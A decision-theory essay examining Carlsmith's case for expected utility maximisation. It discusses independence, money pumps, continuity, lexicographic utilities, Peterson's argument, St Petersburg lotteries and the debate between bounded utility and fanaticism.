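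In Carlsmith's rescue example, an agent can either save one person for certain or take a 1% chance of saving 1,000. If every life counts equally, an agent that squares probabilities values the gamble at 0.01² × 1,000 = 0.1 and the certain rescue at 1, so it saves the one person. An agent that maximizes expected utility values the gamble at 0.01 × 1,000 = 10, so it takes the gamble.

Johanna Thoma and Jonathan Weisberg question whether Buchak's rule explains Allais's choices. Someone who wins a million still doesn't know how the rest of their life will go, so even the "certain" million is a gamble over complete outcomes. One natural way of including this uncertainty makes the rule in Buchak's book risk-seeking. Buchak (2017) responds in *Replies to Commentators*. The problem doesn't arise in Carlsmith's heaven, where God can offer a complete world for certain.

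### What belongs in the outcome

Carlsmith counts nerves and regret as part of the prizes, so he isn't worried that people often violate independence. Winning nothing after turning down a certain million may feel much worse than winning nothing when that was likely anyway. If so, these are different outcomes, and the usual choices in Allais's example don't violate independence.

This doesn't cover everyone with Allais's preferences. In *Risk*, another chapter of his textbook, Schwarz imagines someone near the end of their life whose ticket will be drawn after they die, with the money going to their children. If nobody tells the children about the draw, nobody will feel regret, but the person might still prefer the certain million. Schwarz would add to the outcome the fact that the person took a risk when a safe option was available. This isn't possible in heaven, because nobody in any of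 the worlds took God's gamble, so a chooser who is cautious about God's lotteries does violate independence.

The AI researcher Scott Garrabrant rejects independence because of fairness. He imagines a married couple, Alice and Bob, deciding where to live. Alice prefers Atlanta, but Bob has a stronger preference for Boston, so they would choose Boston. But Bob has an 80% chance of getting a job in California. He would like California much more than either city, and Alice likes it about as much as Boston. Since Bob will probably get what he wants, they agree to move to Atlanta if he doesn't get the job. So they prefer Boston to Atlanta, but they prefer an 80% chance of California and a 20% chance of Atlanta to an 80% chance of California and a 20% chance of Boston. Garrabrant thinks one person can reasonably treat their own competing desires the same way.

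Carlsmith can accommodate a concern for fairness by treating it as a concern about what happens within a world. Schwarz discusses a mother who would rather toss a coin for a treat than give it to either of her children. In Carlsmith's framework, a world where her son Ben wins the toss is different from a world where she hands him the treat, and she can prefer the first. Likewise, moving to Boston after Bob had a good chance at the job can be a different outcome from moving there when he never had a good chance.

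God's wheel, by contrast, isn't part of any world, so whichever world God creates, nobody in it ever had a chance of winning anything on the wheel. It is hard to see how the spin could be fair to them. Garrabrant could answer that if Bob exists in every world God might create, his prospects across all of them matter. But if God creates the Atlanta world, the California world that was supposed to make up for it never exists, and Bob doesn't even remember having had a chance.

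### Paying to avoid a later choice

Carlsmith's money pump for independence works only on people who don't anticipate the second offer, but *Money-Pump Arguments* contains one that works on people who do. To apply it to the agent that squares probabilities, suppose the agent is guaranteed $1 million. It will soon learn whether the winning ticket is numbered from 90 to 100. If so, it can swap the million for a gamble in which ten of those eleven tickets pay $5 million and the other pays nothing.

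By then the agent will want to swap, because the gamble will be worth (10/11)² × 2, or about 1.65, and the million only 1. But from the start, keeping the million now and swapping later is the same as the risky option in Allais's first choice, which is worth 0.9901. So the agent will pay a small fee now to cancel the offer, even though it could have kept the whole million for free by turning down the swap.

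Other people with Allais's preferences would keep the $1 million at the later stage, but they have the same problem in the second choice. If one of them has a 10% chance of $5 million and knows that she will later swap it for $1 million if the ticket turns out to be between 90 and 100, she will pay now to prevent the swap. Gustafsson combines the two cases into one money pump that works on anyone with Allais's preferences. Unlike his argument for the full independence axiom, it doesn't assume completeness.

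In *Money pumps for agents who are ambiguity-averse or ambiguity-seeking*, Elga and Gustafsson (2026) extend this approach to people who would rather bet on an urn with known proportions than on one with unknown proportions. Such people will sometimes pay to avoid learning something before they choose. The proof assumes complete and transitive preferences but not the sure-thing principle.

### Sticking to a plan

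The agent could avoid the fee by planning to turn down the swap and then doing so, which is called resolute choice. This requires more than Thornley's policy for agents with incomplete preferences, because this agent has to turn down a gamble it now values at 1.65 to keep a million it values at 1.

Gustafsson thinks that acting against one's own preferences in this way is irrational. The plan made sense when the alternative was the risky lottery, but by the time of the swap the agent prefers the alternative. If the agent changes its preferences to match the plan, he thinks this supports his view, since the agent had to give up its original preferences. He also denies that having made a plan is in itself a reason to follow it.

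Garrabrant's couple don't have to act against their preferences. If Bob doesn't get the job, they still want to move to Atlanta and wouldn't pay a penny to switch to Boston, because they take into account that they might have moved to California. Their preferences are about the whole plan, including the parts that can no longer happen. Anyone who accepts Decision-Tree Separability thinks those parts no longer matter.

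In *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* (2018), Thoma argues that money pumps don't establish the sure-thing principle, whether people care about gambles for their own sake or only about the outcomes.

If people care about gambles for their own sake, then someone who pays to prevent a later swap is doing what best serves her aims at the time, and she does so again if she later swaps. On this view, we can't even call it irrational to choose an option that is worse whatever happens. For example, someone who tosses a coin to decide which of two friends gets some candy might refuse to add a free extra piece for only one of them, because the toss would no longer give them equal chances.

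If they care only about outcomes, paying the fee is a mistake, because it leaves them worse off whichever ticket wins. But in that case their preferences between gambles aren't aims in themselves, and Thoma thinks rationality leaves people a lot of freedom over them. If the Cookie Monster cares only about how many cookies it eats, it could reasonably choose either 40 cookies for certain or a coin toss for 100, and it could reasonably go against its usual preference to avoid a sure loss. So people with Allais's preferences can turn down the swap and keep their preferences. Thoma concludes that separable preferences are one good way to avoid such losses, but not the only way.

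Gustafsson would reply that a preference between gambles should already include everything the agent cares about, so the agent has no reason to go against it. This reply seems inadequate if the agent cares only about outcomes and is undecided about how much risk to take to get them. A rescuer could value every life equally, adopt a cautious policy for the whole series of choices, and follow it even when a gamble later looks better. To show this is irrational, Carlsmith would need to explain why a chooser who cares only about which world God creates must evaluate each remaining lottery afresh.

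## Continuity, and whether utility has an upper limit

The von Neumann–Morgenstern proof also needs continuity, the condition that no outcome is so good or so bad that even the tiniest chance of it settles a choice. Carlsmith treats continuity as more technical than the other conditions, but he admits that it can look wrong when one of the outcomes is terrible. For example, it implies that a person should accept some risk of death to eat at a good restaurant instead of a mediocre one.

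He thinks this is correct, because probabilities can be as small as we like. The chance of dying while walking a few blocks to the better restaurant is vastly larger than one divided by Graham's number, which is far too large to write out.

Carlsmith also gives an argument that resembles a money pump. Suppose a diner would pay more than $5 for a gourmet meal instead of McDonald's, but prefers McDonald's to any gamble between the gourmet meal and torture, however unlikely the torture. The diner must then prefer the gourmet meal minus $5 to any such gamble. So they would pay $5 to exchange a gamble that almost guarantees the gourmet meal for the certainty of getting it. Carlsmith considers this weaker than his other arguments, because the diner may just be that averse to torture.

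Gustafsson develops the argument in *Money-Pump Arguments* and calls it "almost a money-pump argument". It needs an extra principle, that a rational agent won't pay a fixed amount for something arbitrarily likely to turn out the same as what it could have kept for free. He concedes, with good reason, that this may be less plausible than the principle behind the ordinary pumps. An agent caught by an ordinary pump ends up worse off whatever happens, but the diner who pays $5 is much better off in the one case where the gamble would have ended in torture. The diner has bought some safety, so the only possible objection is that $5 was too much to pay for it.

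That complaint still has force. If torture is infinitely worse than a bad meal, the diner should pay any finite price, not just $5, for any reduction in the risk of torture. Carlsmith calls this "an extreme lifestyle" and asks whether such people really organize their lives around avoiding torture. Accepting continuity only in "easy cases" may not be a rational option either. In *Continuity and catastrophic risk*, Stefánsson (2021) argues that agents who aim to maximize some continuous quantity, such as lifetime income, when there is no risk can't rationally do this while sharing the common intuition against the full axiom.

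Carlsmith makes an exception for infinite values. Someone who values heaven infinitely, and cookies and mud only finitely, may prefer any chance of heaven, however small, with mud otherwise, to a guarantee of cookies. He says that infinities complicate everything in his essays, but doesn't pursue the issue.

### Utilities in tiers

In 1954 the mathematician Melvin Hausner showed that agents who meet the axioms other than continuity still maximize expected utility, except that the utility of an outcome may be a list of numbers. The agent compares the expected values of the first numbers and looks at the second only to break a tie, much as a dictionary orders words. *A Study of Lexicographic Expected Utility* gives a simple derivation of this kind of utility.

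A rescuer could use such a list to avoid Carlsmith's gamble. Suppose they care first about saving somebody and only then about how many people they save. Saving 1,000 people has utility (1, 1,000), saving one has (1, 1), and saving nobody has (0, 0). A 1% chance of saving 1,000 is worth (0.01, 10), which ranks below the sure rescue at (1, 1). This rescuer satisfies completeness, transitivity and independence. But they would also turn down a 99.999% chance of saving 1,000 people to save one for certain, which is much harder to defend.

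The lower tiers also have very little influence. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) considers a case where only one outcome is "infinitely bad". The agent ranks lotteries by their chance of avoiding that outcome, and considers everything else only when those chances are equal. The diner would care about the food only if both restaurants carried exactly the same risk of torture. *VNM expected utility theory* suggests reading the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms as describing the strongest preferences at stake in a given context, so that indifference means not caring enough to give up any chance of something more important.

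### Peterson's direct argument

Carlsmith's third argument, from Martin Peterson, has no continuity axiom. Peterson wanted probabilities and utilities to come first and guide choices, instead of being read off from choices that already meet certain conditions. He assumes that:

1. If all the outcomes of an option have utility u, the option has utility u.
2. If one option has a better outcome than another in every state, and each state is equally likely under both, the first option is better.
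3. Any decision can be restated with equally likely states without changing the utilities of the options.
4. For any small loss t, there is a gain b such that making one of two equally likely outcomes worse by t, and the other better by b, leaves the option exactly as good as before.

The loss t and the gain b must be equal. Suppose a coin toss gives puppies on heads and frogs on tails. If we make heads worse by t and tails better by b, and then make tails worse by t and heads better by b, the result is as good as the original toss, by the fourth axiom. Both outcomes have now changed by b − t. If b were larger than t, both would be better, so the new toss would be better by the second axiom. If b were smaller, the new toss would be worse. Either case would contradict the fourth axiom, so b = t.

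An agent can therefore move utility between equally likely states without changing the value of the option. Suppose puppies have a utility of 9 and frogs 4, and a lottery gives a 20% chance of puppies and an 80% chance of frogs. Across five equally likely states, the lottery's utilities are 9, 4, 4, 4, 4. Moving one unit at a time from the first state to the others gives 8, 5, 4, 4, 4, then 7, 5, 5, 4, 4, then 6, 5, 5, 5, 4, and finally 5, 5, 5, 5, 5. By the first axiom, this last option has a utility of 5, so the original lottery does too. That is also the lottery's expected utility, 0.2 × 9 + 0.8 × 4.

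Carlsmith's main objection is that the fourth axiom fails if utility has an upper limit. If the best possible utility is 1 and a coin toss gives 1 on both heads and tails, no gain on tails can make up for a loss on heads, because tails is already as good as it can be.

This problem looks fixable. The levelling never takes any state above 9 or below 4, so it stays within the range of utilities already in the lottery. The fourth axiom could be restricted to small losses and gains that both fit on the scale, and the proof that b = t would still work for a toss whose outcomes are well inside the limits.

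Carlsmith's other objection is harder to answer. Even without an upper limit, it isn't obvious that the same gain should make up for the same loss at every level of utility. The cautious agent that squares probabilities gives the worse side of a coin toss a weight of 3/4 and the better side 1/4. It needs a gain of 3t on the better side to make up for a loss of t on the worse side, but a gain of only t/3 on the worse side to make up for a loss of t on the better side. The fourth axiom therefore rules this agent out from the start, without giving it a reason to change its mind.

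### Where the limit comes from

In Carlsmith's version of the von Neumann–Morgenstern proof, every utility lies between 0 and 1. These limits come from the finite set of worlds, which must have a best and a worst, and not from the axioms. In his first essay, however, he says that the proof assumes bounded utility, meaning utility with an upper and a lower limit.

Suppose there are infinitely many possible worlds, one in which one person is saved, another in which two are, and so on, but each lottery has only finitely many possible outcomes. An agent whose utility is the number of people saved satisfies all four axioms, since every lottery has a finite expected utility. There is no best world to put at the top of the scale, but we can assign 0 to saving nobody and 1 to saving one person. If the agent is indifferent between saving one person for certain and a chance p of saving 1,000 (and otherwise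 saving nobody), the utility of saving 1,000 is 1/p.

Debreu's theorem, which Carlsmith uses in the separability argument, also applies whether or not utility has an upper limit. For example, if what happens on each of three planets can have any value from 0 to 1, and the agent ranks alternatives by the total, the ranking is continuous and strongly separable, and no total is above 3. Carlsmith's sketch of the proof does seem to need unbounded utility, because it requires every loss to have an outcome that makes up for it, though the theorem doesn't. Only Peterson's argument, as he states it, requires unbounded utility.

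### The St Petersburg lottery

Unbounded utility causes problems once a lottery can have infinitely many outcomes. The standard example is the St Petersburg lottery, which gives a 1/2 chance of 2 units of utility, a 1/4 chance of 4, a 1/8 chance of 8, and so on. Each prize adds 1 to the expected utility, so the total is infinite.

Beckstead and Thomas (2020), in *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values*, credit the economist Kenneth Arrow with the observation that such lotteries violate continuity. Let each unit be one life saved. The St Petersburg lottery is better than saving one person for certain, which is better than saving nobody. Continuity then requires that some nonzero chance of the lottery, with nobody saved otherwise, be worse than saving one person for certain. But if we cap the prize at 2 to the power of a million, the lottery has an expected utility of 1,000,001,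 so a one-in-a-million chance of it is worth slightly more than saving one person for certain. The uncapped lottery is at least as good. We can use a higher cap for smaller chances, so no nonzero chance of the uncapped lottery is worse than saving one person.

The St Petersburg lottery is also better than each of its possible prizes. This conflicts with the last of Savage's seven postulates, which roughly requires that one option be at least as good as another if it is at least as good as everything the other might yield. If we add one life to every prize, the original lottery is still better than each of the improved prizes, so by Savage's postulate it is at least as good as the improved lottery. But the improved lottery saves one more person whatever happens, so it should be better.

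Savage's axioms therefore imply that utility is bounded, although he didn't realize this at first. *Utility need not be bounded*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the axioms are at fault. It describes a revised set that permits unbounded utility, includes the St Petersburg lottery only as a "second-class" option, and excludes some stranger infinite games altogether. A commenter objects that people give the excluded games some credence and have preferences about them, so leaving them out makes the problem too easy.

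Christiano (2022), in *Impossibility results for unbounded utilities*, derives a contradiction without assuming a utility function, completeness or transitivity. He supposes that there is a baseline outcome X₀ and an endless series of outcomes X₁, X₂, X₄, X₈ and so on, each more than twice as good as the one before. More exactly, each is worse than an even chance of the next one and X₀, and X₀ is worse than an even chance of X₀ and X₁. Now take the lottery

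½X₀ + ¼X₁ + ⅛X₂ + 1⁄16 X₄ + …

and replace each prize with the even chance that is better than it. The ½ chance of X₀ becomes ¼X₀ + ¼X₁, the ¼ chance of X₁ becomes ⅛X₀ + ⅛X₂, and so on. The chances of X₀ add up to ½ again, and all the other chances are the same as before. Every prize has been swapped for something better, and the result is the original lottery. If improving every prize improves a lottery, this lottery is better than itself.

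Several commenters reply that the proof mixes infinitely many lotteries, which the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem never requires. One suggests that unbounded utility is fine as long as extreme outcomes are unlikely enough. For example, a lottery with a 1 in 4ⁿ chance of saving 2ⁿ people, for every whole number n from 1 upwards, saves one person on average. Christiano thinks banning infinite lotteries gives up the spirit of unbounded utility. If a person might face infinitely many decisions, their parents, whose choices affected all those decisions, were already facing an infinite lottery.

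Another approach is to give these lotteries infinite values that can still be compared. *Evaluating the Infinite* (2025) uses hyperreal numbers, which include infinite quantities of different sizes, so that a 50% chance of the St Petersburg lottery is worth half as much as the lottery itself. This restores some sensible comparisons, but the theory still violates continuity. Continuity can hold for every lottery, including infinite ones, only if utility is bounded.

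### Long shots and safe bets

If saving N lives has a utility of N, utility has no upper limit. If it instead has a utility of N/(N + 1,000), utility still rises with every extra life saved but never reaches 1.

| Choice | Utility N | Utility N/(N + 1,000) |
|---|---|---|
| One life for certain, or a 1% chance of 1,000 | Gamble (10 against 1) | Gamble (0.005 against 0.001) |
| One life for certain, or a one-in-a-million chance of a billion | Gamble (1,000 against 1) | Certain rescue (0.001 against 0.000001) |
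| A billion lives for certain, or a trillion with a 1-in-100,000 risk of saving nobody | Gamble (about a trillion against a billion) | Certain rescue (0.999999 against 0.99999) |

Both agents accept Carlsmith's original gamble. In the second choice, the bounded agent would refuse even if the gamble could save a trillion lives or more, because a one-in-a-million chance can never be worth more than 0.000001 to it. The unbounded agent will accept a gamble with any chance of success, however small, if it could save enough lives. Philosophers call this fanaticism, which Tarsney (2026) defines in *Small Probabilities and High Stakes* as the view that one should give up any finite amount of value for a tiny chance of a gain if the gain is large enough.

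An upper limit on utility doesn't by itself settle which long shots to refuse. If we replace 1,000 in the formula with a trillion, the agent takes the one-in-a-million chance of a billion lives after all. So does an agent who values every life equally and whose possible outcomes stop at a billion lives. We also have to specify where utility levels off, and the axioms don't determine that.

The bounded agent looks worst in the third choice, but Beckstead and Thomas argue that some problem of this kind is unavoidable. They imagine a dying person who has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for one that gives ten years with probability 0.999, then for one that gives 100 years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each trade multiplies the prize by ten and lowers the chance of winning by only 0.1%. After 50,000 trades, the chance of getting anything is below one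 in 10²¹. A person who refuses every such trade beyond some point is timid, and one who accepts them all is reckless. Someone who thinks that each trade is an improvement but that the last ticket is worse than the first violates transitivity.

Under expected utility theory, recklessness corresponds to utility with no upper limit, and timidity to utility with an upper limit. Buchak's risk-weighted theory doesn't avoid the choice between them. The agent that squares probabilities won't give up a certain rescue for a 1% chance of saving 1,000 people, but it will for a one-in-a-million chance of saving ten trillion, which it values at 0.000001² × 10 trillion = 10. Ignoring very small probabilities creates other problems. In a version that Beckstead and Thomas consider, helping 10⁸⁰ people with a probability just below the cut-off is no better than helping one person with a probability just above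 it.

Timid agents also take strange long shots. Suppose N in the bounded formula counts everyone who has ever been saved, and historians are almost sure that a billion people already have been. Saving another 1,000 would then add about 10⁻¹² to the agent's utility. Suppose also that there is a one-in-a-million chance that the histories are false and nobody has been saved. A plan that saves one person only in that case would add about 10⁻⁹, so the agent prefers it to one that is almost certain to save 1,000 people. The agent would find it hard to avoid this by leaving the distant past out of the calculation, since the outcomes in Carlsmith's heaven are whole worlds.

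Wilkinson (2020) similarly objects, in *In Defense of Fanaticism*, that people who reject fanaticism must let their choices depend on remote events they can't affect, including events in ancient Egypt, and must turn down trades that look attractive. He concludes that fanaticism is the lesser evil. *Why I'm a fanatic*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, adds that the St Petersburg paradoxes reflect the oddity of infinite mathematics, which is a problem for many views. But Christiano's proof uses only preferences and a dominance principle, so a fanatic has to say which of them to give up. Beckstead and Thomas also show that, on weak assumptions, a reckless agent must prefer any chance of an infinite good to any guaranteed finite good, as in Carlsmith's heaven example.

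In *In Defence of Moderation*, Barrett argues that some of the objections to rejecting fanaticism affect only the less plausible moderate views, and that fanatics face the rest too. If he is right, the case for fanaticism is weaker, though his argument wouldn't establish where utility levels off.

Carlsmith tentatively favors an upper limit on utility. In his first essay, he says that a 1% chance isn't too small to act on, but that he doesn't know how to tell which chances are too small. His best guess is "something about bounded utility functions", though he hasn't worked out the details and doesn't expect to like them.

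His own argument from the drowning people raises a problem for this guess. Suppose a billion people are drowning, and a rescuer can either save one at random or take a one-in-a-million chance of saving them all. The gamble makes each person a thousand times more likely to live, so they would all want the rescuer to take it. The bounded agent in the table refuses. Kosonen (2022), in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, proves more generally that if the value of an outcome is the sum of the values of what it contains, decision theories with bounded utility sometimes favour options that are better for no one and worse for some. If everyone's preference for the gamble justifies choosing a 1% chance of saving 1,000 people over saving one for certain, it is hard to see why it wouldn't also justify the gamble with a billion.

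A LessWrong reader criticizes Carlsmith's series for mentioning unbounded utility and paradoxical games only in passing. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky had compared the theorems about utility to searchlights that all point in the same direction. The reader replies that these problems are like warning lights that also all point the same way, to a place labelled "here be monsters". The criticism seems fair, because Carlsmith favours using expected-utility reasoning to choose a career, even one whose work probably won't matter. The finite theorems are sound, but they apply whether an agent takes or refuses a one-in-a-million chance of saving a billion people.
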